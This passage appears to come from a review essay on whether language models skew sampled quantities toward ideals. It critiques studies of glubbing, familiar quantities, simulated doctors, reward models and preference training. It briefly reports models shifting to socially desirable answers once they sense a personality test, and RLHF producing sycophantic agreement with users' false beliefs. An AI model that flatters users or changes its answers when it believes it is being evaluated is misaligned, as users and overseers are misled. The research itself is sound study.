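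A model that favours the number 42 could seem to have a small value bias in the glubbing experiment, because 42 is slightly below the mean of 45. But it would favour 42 whichever numbers had the best grades, so this preference cannot explain why the samples differ between conditions. That difference, 10.2 hours in the original experiment, is stronger evidence of value bias than the distance of either condition's average from 45.

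*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. Each model produced 1,000 numbers for each distribution, one at a time. Ten models failed all 15 statistical tests, and the other passed one. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in a single reply, the best passed 40% of the tests.

In a more natural task, six models described people whose heights were supposed to have a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The heights averaged between 171.3 and 173.0 cm, with standard deviations of only 0.9 to 5.6 cm. The means were too high by 0.2 to 0.4 of the intended standard deviation, although no height was described as better than another in the prompt. In the same units, GPT-4's glubbing shifts were 0.12 upwards and 0.57 downwards. The upward shift is smaller than these errors, which other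 models made without any stated ideal, so it means little without the control condition.

The closest match to glubbing without grades is an experiment by Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They gave two small models 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked them to continue the list, testing each model with seven different means. The first new number was significantly off-centre in 10 of the 14 cases, and too low in nine of those. With a mean of 50, for example, the first number from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.7. Later numbers moved back towards the correct mean.

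Yan and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its general expectations at first because a list written by someone else is unfamiliar. They think it follows the list more closely once its own numbers are part of the text. Since the glubbing prompt asks for only one number, a model might give low answers just because it is still relying on those expectations. GPT-4 did not give low answers in the control condition, but a rerun on any other model would need the same control.

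The order of the options can also affect a model's choices. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked a model to choose at random from left, right, up, down and fire. It favoured "up", but when they moved "up" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right", which were now in the middle. They also told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting each one equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever inspected one of the servers, so an attacker who noticed this would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a truly random guard.

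Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number between 0 and 1, the larger models could convert it into a correct draw from the requested distribution, but these models cannot reliably produce the randomness themselves.

### The lack of tests on current models

The glubbing results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have published a run of the full experiment on a current leading model. The closest is *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an informal set of experiments from May 2026 on GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by then. One prompt listed twelve glubbing values from 36 to 54, with better grades for higher values, and asked for a representative value that ignored the grades. Across four invented activities, the answers to such prompts showed practically no shift. This suggests the model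 can ignore the grades when told to, but the published prompts don't include a plain request for a number, which is where a value bias would appear.

The studies of random sampling include recent models, and their results suggest that repeating the original experiment would not be enough. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a hundred runs are little more informative than one, however small the p-value. A convincing rerun would use many different lists and wordings, ask explicitly for a random draw, and compare the spread of the answers as well as their average.

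## Tests of language models on familiar quantities

The glubbing prompts specified which amounts were good. Users rarely specify this, so in everyday use a value bias would have to come from ideals the model acquired in training. Sivaprasad and colleagues looked for such a bias in 500 familiar quantities from ten domains, including education, health, money, politics and travel. The quantities included the number of graffiti incidents reported in a city in a month, trees a person plants in a year, and countries a person visits in a lifetime.

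### The survey of 500 quantities

For each quantity, the researchers put their usual three questions to GPT-4, for the average, the ideal and a single value, and calculated alpha from the answers. For loads of laundry in a week, for example, GPT-4 gave an average of 2.06, an ideal of 3.15 and a sample of 4.1. The average is below the ideal, so the sign is −1:

α = (2.06 − 4.1) × (−1) = 2.04

Alpha is positive, so laundry counts as a case of value bias, even though the sample went almost twice as far as the ideal.

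GPT-4 gave usable samples for 444 quantities, and 304 of them (68%) fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. Tossing a coin for each quantity would give about 222 and almost never 304. The quantities overlap, so the result is less certain than that comparison suggests. For instance, the list includes both glasses and cups of water drunk in a day, and two entries for community clean-up events. On their project page, Sivaprasad and colleagues write that samples "overwhelmingly" lean towards the ideal, which is too strong for a result with 140 exceptions. The count also doesn't show how far the samples moved.

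The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. The appendix prints all three questions for 38 quantities, and each sample question is just the ideal question with the word "ideal" removed. GPT-4 had to give the average number of lies "a person tells in a week", the ideal number "for a person to tell in a week", and, for the sample, the number "for a person to tell in a week". The last of these sounds like a request for advice. If GPT-4 sometimes answered it as a question about the ideal, its samples would lean towards the ideal. The questions in Bear and colleagues' human study had the same flaw.

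Some entries in the appendix's list of quantities make the questions even less clear. One is the amount of emergency savings "recommended for a person", so even the question about the average is about a recommendation. Several others, such as the average number of apps on a smartphone, already contain the word "average".

### How skew can look like a value bias

Most people get no parking tickets in a year, but a few get several, so the average is above zero, while the ideal is zero. A model that answered "zero" would have a positive alpha even though it would be right about most people.

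The same thing can happen with any quantity that has a long tail of high values. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that the most common value of such a distribution can be far from its mean. In the television example near the start, the average answer was 2.85 hours but the most likely one was 2. With an ideal of 1.85 hours, a model that always gave the most likely answer would have an alpha of 0.85 hours, even though value had no influence on its answers. Models do tend to answer this way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who studied why chatbots repeat the same jokes, describe models that collapse to a single typical response when users ask them directly.

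Skew works in the opposite direction when the ideal is above the average. A few keen readers raise the average number of books read in a year, so the typical number is below the average, while the ideal is above it. Here skew would hide a value bias instead of imitating one. Suppose that typical answers fall short of the average by a distance d for every quantity, and that value moves samples a distance b towards the ideal. Then

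- α = b + d when the ideal is below the average
- α = b − d when the ideal is above the average

The mean of the two alphas is b, the value bias with skew removed. Researchers can therefore separate value bias from skew if they have enough quantities of both kinds and put them on a common scale.

The appendix doesn't list results for individual quantities in the full survey, but skew alone could explain the overall result only if most of the quantities had ideals below their averages. If value had no influence and every sample fell below the average, a sample would land on the ideal's side only when the ideal was also below the average, so 68% of the quantities would need an ideal below the average. If only 80% of samples fell below the average, 81% of the quantities would need one.

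GPT-4's ideals were probably not that one-sided. The appendix lists only about 280 entries, but on a rough reading, fewer than half are things most people would want less of. Of the 26 environmental entries, 19 are things people generally want more of, such as composting or saving energy. Skew could account for part of the result, but it is unlikely to explain 304 of 444 by itself unless GPT-4's ideals were very different from most people's or the good things on the list were skewed the other way. The ambiguous wording is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a model that was giving advice would shift its answers towards the ideal whether that meant raising or lowering them.

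The appendix lists individual results for three smaller tests: quantities from the human study, recovery times from a simulated doctor, and ratings of how typical certain examples are. The table shows how often the answer fell on the ideal's side in each test.

| Test | Ideal below average | Ideal above average |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities from the human study | 22 of 30 | 2 of 6 |
| Simulated doctor | 21 of 30 | 4 of 4 |
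| Ratings of typical examples | 15 of 22 | 24 of 24 |

### A column of small numbers

The individual samples suggest that GPT-4 tended to give small numbers whatever the quantity. This would explain more simply than skew why the samples in the first row of the table lean towards the ideal only when it is low. GPT-4's reported averages for these 36 quantities range from 0.55 to 2,400, but 32 of its samples are between 2 and 6. Besides the 3.7 calories a day mentioned earlier, they include 3.2 hours of sleep a night, 3.05 minutes a day on social media, and 2.97 swear words a day, for which its reported average is 80.

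The results at a temperature of zero are even more uniform. The sample is exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities from the human study, and between 2 and 4 for the other ten.

A program that answered "3" to every question would do better on this test than GPT-4 did. Its answer would fall on the same side of the average as the ideal for 26 of the 36 quantities, compared with 24 for GPT-4. Its p-value would be 0.006, compared with the 0.033 that the researchers reported for GPT-4. Most of the averages are above 3 and most of the ideals are below the average, so any small number tends to fall on the correct side. The program would also be correct on laundry, where the average is below 3 and the ideal is above the average.

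The cause may be the prompt, which in the 2024 version of the paper told GPT-4 that there was no correct answer and that it should be spontaneous and enter the first number that came to mind. This may have led GPT-4 to answer without regard to the question. If the full survey used the same prompt, its samples could have the same fault. But a constant small answer has much the same effect as extreme skew, so it too could explain the full result only if most of the ideals were low.

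This fault also undermines a comparison with people. Sivaprasad and colleagues divided each alpha by the distance between average and ideal, did the same for Bear and colleagues' participants, and found a correlation of −0.02 between the two sets. They concluded that the model's value system does not correlate with that of humans. But if the sample is always about 3, alpha depends mostly on the units of the question. GPT-4's sample for television was 7% of the way from average to ideal. If the question had used minutes, the average would have been about 202 and the ideal 111. The same answer, 3.25, would then have been 219% of the way, with no change in GPT-4's values.

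Dividing by the distance also produces huge numbers when the average and ideal are almost the same. For car washes in a year, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.02, an ideal of 12.0 and a sample of 3.34, so the scaled alpha is 8.68/0.02, or 434. The next largest in magnitude, for miles walked in a week, is −67, and most of the rest are between −3 and 3. If the correlation included car washes, that point would largely determine it. The correlation of −0.02 is therefore no evidence that people's ideals and the model's differ, or that they agree.

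The reported ideals are a better basis for comparison, because GPT-4 gave them in answer to a clear question. It gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, whereas people's average ideal was zero for only one, cheating on a partner. For the share of high-school students who drink, GPT-4's ideal was 0% and people's average was 13.71%. GPT-4 seems stricter than people, but part of the gap comes from averaging. If 49 people say the ideal is zero and one says 50%, their average is 1%, while ten nearly identical answers from one model can easily average exactly zero.

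### A simulated doctor

In a case study, GPT-4 played a doctor who estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. As in the survey, the researchers asked for an average, an ideal and a sample, this time repeating each question 100 times. The ideal was shorter than the average for 30 sets, and the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 26 of the 35. If either side were equally likely, the probability of getting at least 26 would be about 0.3%.

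For fever, fatigue, nausea and jaundice, the average recovery time was 4.9, the ideal 2.5 and the sample 4.2. The results table gives no units and has only 34 rows, one of which appears twice. Across these rows, the samples have a mean of 5.6, about 5% below the mean of 5.9 for the reported averages.

Rounding may account for some of this. For 27 of the 34 rows, the reported average ends in exactly .5, which is odd for the mean of 100 answers. GPT-4 may have given the midpoint of a range, such as two to three weeks, almost every time. Its samples and ideals are more often whole numbers. For three heart, stroke and movement conditions, for example, the average was 12.5, the ideal 12.0 and the sample 12.0 or 12.1. Of the 21 samples that moved towards a shorter ideal, 13 moved by half a unit or less. GPT-4 would produce the same pattern if it tended to give midpoints for averages and the lower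 whole number for everything else.

Skew could also contribute, since complications keep a few patients ill for a long time and raise the average. But it would not explain the four rows in which both the ideal and the sample were longer than the average. Those rows favour a value bias, but if each sample were equally likely to fall above or below the average, all four would still fall above it one time in 16.

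Sivaprasad and colleagues call the result an obvious patient-safety concern for medical agents, but they did not compare any of the numbers with patients' actual recovery times. The "average" is GPT-4's own estimate, and if that estimate was too long, a shorter sample could be more accurate.

Some of the averages cannot be right for any patient group. GPT-4 gave an average recovery time of 12.5 for tremors, stiffness, slowed movement and balance problems, the classic signs of Parkinson's disease, from which people do not recover. It gave an average of 4.5 for fever, headache, excessive salivation and muscle spasms, which resemble rabies, a disease that is almost always fatal once symptoms appear. The case study shows that GPT-4 can give a shorter time when the question doesn't ask for an average. Testing whether this would harm patients would require real recovery data and a decision that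 depends on the estimate, such as when to send someone home.

### Ratings of typical examples

The third test uses ratings to avoid skewed quantities. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 48 descriptions from Bear and Knobe's study of typical examples. GPT-4 rated each one from 0 to 7 on how average and how ideal it was, and on how good, how paradigmatic and how prototypical an example it was. The researchers combined the last three ratings into one typicality score.

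For two descriptions, the average and ideal ratings were equal. For 39 of the other 46, the typicality score differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal rating, sometimes by a lot. A two-month tour of Europe with a private limousine got 0 as an average vacation, 7 as an ideal one and 6.33 for typicality. Like people, GPT-4 gave the sweet, story-telling grandmother a higher typicality score than the sometimes grumpy one, although it rated the sweet one as less average.

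One of the ratings in the score is for "good example", a phrase that people may take to mean "good", as Kim and Murphy objected. A language model might do the same. The appendix lists the three ratings separately, and the result holds for "prototypical" alone, where 31 of the 46 ratings are on the ideal's side, 13 equal the average rating and two are on the other side.

GPT-4's "prototypical" ratings differed from its average ratings more consistently for excellent examples than for poor ones. When the ideal rating was higher than the average rating, the "prototypical" rating was also higher in 23 of 24 cases. When the ideal rating was lower, the "prototypical" rating was lower in only 8 of 22 cases and equal to the average rating in 12. In the experiments by Kominsky and colleagues, information about what was good likewise influenced people's first thoughts more than information about what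 was bad.

A general tendency to rate typicality higher than averageness would also produce some of this imbalance. Both descriptions with equal average and ideal ratings scored higher for typicality, which is weak evidence of such a tendency. But it can't explain all of the imbalance, because it would also have raised the ratings of poor examples, and only two of those went up.

These ratings are the most consistent evidence of a value bias in familiar concepts, but they concern judgement rather than sampling. GPT-4 scored the descriptions it was given and didn't have to come up with a vacation or a grandmother itself, which is the process the theory describes.

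### An informal rerun in 2026

*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, an exploratory study by one person, repeated the three questions with GPT-4o mini for 25 everyday quantities, asking each question ten times. Alpha was positive for 11 of the 25. For several others it was exactly zero, because the model gave the same number for the average, the ideal and the sample. The samples for sleep went past the ideal, while those for sugary drinks moved away from it by slightly more than the distance between the average and the ideal.

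These results give little sign of a general value bias, but the rerun differed from the original survey in more than the model. Its question for the sample was about how many hours a person "sleeps in a night", which clearly concerns what people do. If the original result came from GPT-4 partly giving advice, this wording should weaken or remove the effect. Neither study tested one model with both versions of the question, which would show how much the wording matters.

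Across temperatures from 0 to 1.2, the mean scaled alpha for 15 quantities stayed between −0.07 and 0. Between English and German, alpha changed direction for only two of 15 quantities, television and phone checks. Telling the model to answer as a neutral statistician did not reliably reduce the shift, and it increased the shift for recovery from pneumonia.

The rerun's most useful addition to the original survey was a comparison with outside data. For 24 quantities, the author checked whether the model's sample or its reported average was closer to a real-world figure. The sample was closer for 10, further away for 8, and equally close for 6. A sample that differs from the model's reported average is therefore not necessarily less accurate. The rerun used few quantities and a small, old model, so it cannot settle whether current leading models have the bias.

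### Socially desirable answers

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents have found a similar tilt towards answers that people approve of. Psychologists call this tilt *social desirability bias* when it occurs in people, who tend to report drinking less and voting more than they do.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many of its questions the models saw. According to Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, a model that has answered a handful of questions can infer that it is taking a personality test. Every model's answers then shifted towards the desirable end of the scales, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, enough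 to move an average person past almost nine people in ten.

Skewed quantities and mismatched units cannot explain this shift, because the questions stayed the same and only their number changed. But it appears when the model has signs that someone is evaluating it, whereas the theory of value bias predicts a shift even in answers about strangers' television habits. Salecha and colleagues measured how models describe themselves, and a model has no known true level of extraversion to compare with its answers. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, question whether personality tests designed for people apply to language models at all.

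Models have no known true trait levels to compare their answers with, so Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, wrote 50 fictional characters with known personality profiles and had nine models answer questionnaires in character. The models answered once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The two sets of answers consistently differed by a large amount on ordinary rating scales, but by much less when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements. This shows that models can identify which answers look good and that rating scales let them choose those answers. Because the study measured the difference between honest answers and deliberate faking, it does not show that models favor such answers without instructions.

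Simulated opinion polls are closer to the survey of familiar quantities, because real answers exist for comparison. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) compared models' answers with those from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The models' answers were too concentrated on socially acceptable options, and rewording the questions brought the answers closer to the real distribution. Real respondents also make themselves look good, so the survey probably has the same bias, and the models' answers showed it more strongly.

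### Predicting that people are more rational than they are

Rationality is another kind of ideal. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) had several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, predict how people choose between gambles, and compared the predictions with a large set of real decisions. The predictions were closer than people's actual choices to *expected value theory*, in which people always pick the option with the highest average payoff.

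Many people would choose a certain $70 over an 80% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $80 on average. Expected value theory predicts that everyone will take the gamble. If a model predicts that nearly everyone will take it, its predictions match the choices of someone who always maximizes expected value.

People also expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues found that models and people drew highly correlated inferences from someone else's decisions. The models had apparently learned how people expect others to behave, rather than how they do behave. This fits a value bias, but it also fits the simpler explanation that models reproduce a common human misconception. If writers describe others as more rational than they are, a model that imitates the writing perfectly will do so too.

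Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models' own decisions with experiments that economists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, advanced large models often gave rational answers. In tasks about preferences, more advanced models gave more human-like answers, so they were not more rational in every kind of task.

The pattern also depends on the kind of decision. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well language models predict people's real choices in games and lotteries. Tuned models predicted people better than their base versions in one-off games, where people often choose roughly as theory recommends. The tuned models did worse than the base versions in repeated bargaining and similar games, where people respond to how the other player has treated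 them.

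## Evidence on where the pull towards the ideal comes from

A value bias could come from the text a base model learns to predict, from how the model generalises from that text, or from later training on what people prefer.

### Reporting bias and advice in the training text

People rarely write down what everyone already knows, so text over-represents unusual events and under-represents likely ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) calls this *reporting bias*. For example, writers seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, according to *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022). *The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the bias in large collections of text and found that writers mentioned an object's colour less often when it had one typical colour than when it came in several.

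Reporting bias can exaggerate bad outcomes as well as good ones. Plane crashes make the news because they are terrible, so a model that copied their frequency in text would overestimate how often they happen. Reporting bias could explain a pull towards the ideal only if writers over-reported ideal values in particular. Advice could have this effect, since an article about sleep is likely to recommend eight hours, while few people write down how long they slept last night.

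Suppose that 70% of the sleep figures in a model's training text describe what people do, with an average of 6.7 hours, and the other 30% are recommendations of 8 hours. A model that reproduced these figures in the same proportions would give samples averaging 0.7 × 6.7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.09 hours, which is 30% of the way from the actual average to the ideal. It would have a value bias just from learning which numbers tend to appear near the word "sleep".

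Researchers could test whether samples are a mixture of this kind or follow the product of likelihood and value. A mixture can have two clusters, one around what people do and one around the recommendation, and the size of the shift depends on how much of the text is advice. The product of two bell curves has a single peak, and the shift grows with the spread of the quantity. Researchers can't distinguish the two explanations using only the average samples that Sivaprasad and colleagues report for familiar quantities.

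Over-reported figures can't explain the glubbing results, because there was no earlier text about glubbing. GPT-4 would have needed a more general tendency, such as giving a high number after a passage in which doctors recommend a lot of something, and it could have learned that from ordinary text too.

Earlier studies found that small models amplify reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the typical colours of objects, and its results suggest that very large models can overcome some forms of this bias. If the same were true of amounts, and reporting bias were the main cause of value bias, value bias should shrink as models grow.

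### Why preference training favours approved answers

In preference training, each answer receives a numerical *reward*. It usually comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The training aims for high rewards but includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

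Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a penalty that is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The setting β determines the penalty's weight.

*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

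r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging shows that log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the earlier formula for likelihood times value, with r/β as the value. In the following example, a base model gives three possible answers to a question about hours of television, and raters prefer the lower numbers.

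| Answer | Reward | Base model | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Average answer | | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The method therefore aims to tilt the model towards approved answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as generalised Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective, so tuned models may not follow the formula exactly.

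However, the answer a rater approves is not always the ideal one. If someone asks how much television people watch, a careful rater should reward the accurate figure, and training would then make the samples more accurate. The formula predicts a value bias only if ideal-sounding figures earn higher rewards even on factual questions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition while studying why models agree with users' false beliefs. They proved that preference training changes the average of any trait by

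Cov(trait, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's own answers. In the television example with β = 1, the covariance between hours and exp(r) is −1.22 and Z is 2.15. The average therefore changes by −0.56, from 2.5 to about 1.9. If the reward were unrelated to the number of hours, the covariance would be zero and the average would stay at 2.5.

Common preference data may contain little reward for good values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' values hardly changed during preference training. In two standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. The models had mostly acquired their values by the end of earlier instruction tuning, a stage this derivation doesn't cover. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that raters like familiar text. Rewarding it would strengthen the descriptive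 component instead.

### Base and tuned models of different sizes

Sivaprasad and colleagues repeated their survey of 500 familiar quantities on other models, including five Llama models in both base and tuned versions. The table shows the fraction of samples that were on the same side of the average as the ideal.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 0.539 | 0.607 | 0.068 |
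| Llama-2-13b | 0.613 | 0.642 | 0.029 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.622 | 0.688 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3-8b | 0.608 | 0.716 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-70b | 0.726 | 0.777 | 0.051 |

They conclude that the pull seems to start in pretraining (the training on text that produces a base model), that preference training strengthens it, and that it grows with model size. In their limitations section, they are more cautious and call the origin under-explored.

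The first conclusion is partly right. Four of the five base models scored significantly above one half, so preference training can't be the only reason samples fall on the ideal's side. But skewed quantities, questions that sound like requests for advice, and a habit of giving small numbers could all raise these fractions without any influence of value, in base models too. Base models also tend to continue a question instead of answering it, which makes their numbers harder to interpret.

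Tuning raised the fraction in all five pairs, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Sivaprasad and colleagues give the number of usable quantities only for GPT-4, which had 444. If the other models had about as many, a gap between two models would need to be roughly 6 points to exceed ordinary sampling error. The gaps for Llama-2-13b and Llama-3-70b are smaller than that, two others only just exceed it, and the gap for Llama-3-8b is clearly larger. If tuning made no difference, all five pairs would show an increase by chance one time in 32, so tuned models probably score higher.

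The higher scores don't show that tuning moved the samples, because each model's alpha depends on its own reported average. Suppose a base model gives 3 hours of television as both the average and the sample, and its ideal is 2 hours. If tuning corrects the reported average to the true value of 3.5 and the sample stays at 3, alpha rises from 0 to 0.5 only because the reported average became more accurate. Tuning also usually includes training on instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that preference training in particular caused the increase.

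Larger models scored higher than smaller ones within each Llama family, both before and after tuning. Some of the differences were small, such as the increase from 0.613 to 0.622 between the two larger Llama-2 base models. GPT-4 scored 0.680, lower than the tuned Llama-3-8b, which has only eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The argument about model size rests partly on larger models having smaller p-values, but a p-value also depends on the number of quantities. If samples fall on the ideal's side for 60 of 100 quantities, p is about 0.06. For 240 of 400, the fraction is the same but p is below 0.0001. Small differences in the fraction also change p a lot. The increase from 0.613 to 0.622 made p nearly nine times smaller.

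Even a real increase in the fraction could be because larger models make fewer mistakes, rather than because value influences them more. Suppose 75% of a model's sensible answers lean towards the ideal, but 40% of all its answers are random numbers, which fall on either side equally often. The fraction would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65. For a larger model with the same lean and no random answers, it would be 0.75.

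The published figures also contain unexplained inconsistencies. The text mentions 15 models, but the table lists 14. The table gives GPT-4's fraction as 0.680, although 304 of 444 is 0.685. Three pairs of models from different companies, such as Claude and the tuned Llama-2-70b, have identical fractions, but their p-values differ by less than half a percent. The same counts should give identical p-values, and even slightly different counts would usually change them by more than that.

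### Swapping the tuning data

A stronger design varies the base model and the tuning data separately. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times to see how much the results varied by chance, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as framing and anchoring. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of Llama and Mistral versions that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets.

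This design can show which stage matters more for the overall pattern, since the researchers controlled both. But the biases weren't necessarily visible before tuning. On one measure of whether beliefs distort logical judgements, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates latent biases that tuning brings out. Applying the same swap to the survey of familiar quantities would test whether this is also true of value bias.

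### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may inherit values that the raters never expressed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Some of the same researchers had earlier scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

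To test this more broadly, Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had grouped words into *agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. They ranked the words by reward for 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply scored some words higher regardless of the question would have favoured the same words both times.

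Llama-based models lean towards agency only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than Llama-based models did for the best thing and lower for the worst. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher for one question also ranked them higher for the other.

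The researchers then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves by computing the log probability that small Gemma and Llama models gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer. The pattern, including the reversal for the worst thing, appeared in both the tuned versions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

They also compared whole vocabularies by running the preference-training formula backwards. If a tuned model equals a base model times exp(r/β), then the reward is β log(π/π₀) plus a constant. Any two models therefore define an *implicit reward*, the one that would turn the first into the second. The raw logarithm exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

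½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

With p from Gemma and q from Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score in the vocabulary, 0.50, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol, −0.39. Across 21 pairs of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap generally widened with model size. It may have widened partly because larger models concentrate more of their probability on one word, and the measure gives more weight to likely tokens.

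To test what causes the difference in reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely removed it. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even more towards communion, and its gap with Llama remained even with the most data tested.

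Because the preference data were the same, the remaining differences must come from the starting models. These models had already been tuned, so the training runs alone can't show that the values came from pretraining. The log probabilities of the purely pretrained versions provide that evidence, but they don't show which texts or design choices made Gemma and Llama differ. The researchers also trained their reward models by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which may have made inherited values harder to change.

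The inheritance affects preference training twice, because the base model influences both π₀ and the reward. Suppose the reward is h(y) + c log π₀(y), where h is what the raters care about and c is the strength of the inherited part. The tuned probabilities are then proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + c/β) × exp(h(y)/β)

If a base model is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", then with c = 0.5 and β = 1 that ratio rises to 2.8, even if the raters like both answers equally.

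These experiments show that pretraining can give models different ideals. They don't test whether those ideals affect answers to factual questions, because every prompt asked explicitly for the best or worst thing. They also compare models only with each other, so they can't detect any bias that all the models share.

### Copying reported biases

Models can also adopt preferences that a prompt attributes to people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some prompts added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other. When the guaranteed payment was also 10 units, 37.5% of runs accepted it in the currency people preferred but not in the other, and 17%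 did so when it was only 5 units.

The effect was about as strong when the prompt said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show a preference for Tenits as a currency, since anyone would take the larger amount if the two currencies were worth the same. GPT-4o still inferred that preference in every run.

In another study, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. On average, Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading that people avoided losses, and about 0.93 times as heavily after reading that they sought gains. GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, but less. The number of participants in the experiment, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

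The last study used real scientific abstracts that describe loss aversion as a bias. After reading one that reported a weight of 1.96 for losses, GPT-4o used a weight of 1.79, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. An abstract reporting 1.07 led to a weight of 1.04. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following that instruction. The first three studies are better evidence of copying because their prompts didn't include it.

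All of these biases came from the prompt, so the studies don't show that training on the same papers would have a similar effect. The models also copied what people do when deciding what to choose, which is the reverse of value bias, where a model's idea of what is good affects its estimate of what people do. To test for value bias from training text, researchers could train two copies of a base model on documents about an invented hobby, with identical figures but opposite medical advice, then ask each copy how much time a randomly chosen person spends on it.

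## Studies of model-based agents choosing among many options

In the tests on glubbing, television and recovery times, models gave numbers that nobody then used. Agents act on what they sample, and researchers have tested them on tasks such as recommending brands, buying products and finding the best of several buttons. In most of these studies, the agents favoured some options for poor reasons, but those reasons were seldom closely related to an ideal.

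### Where samples enter an agent

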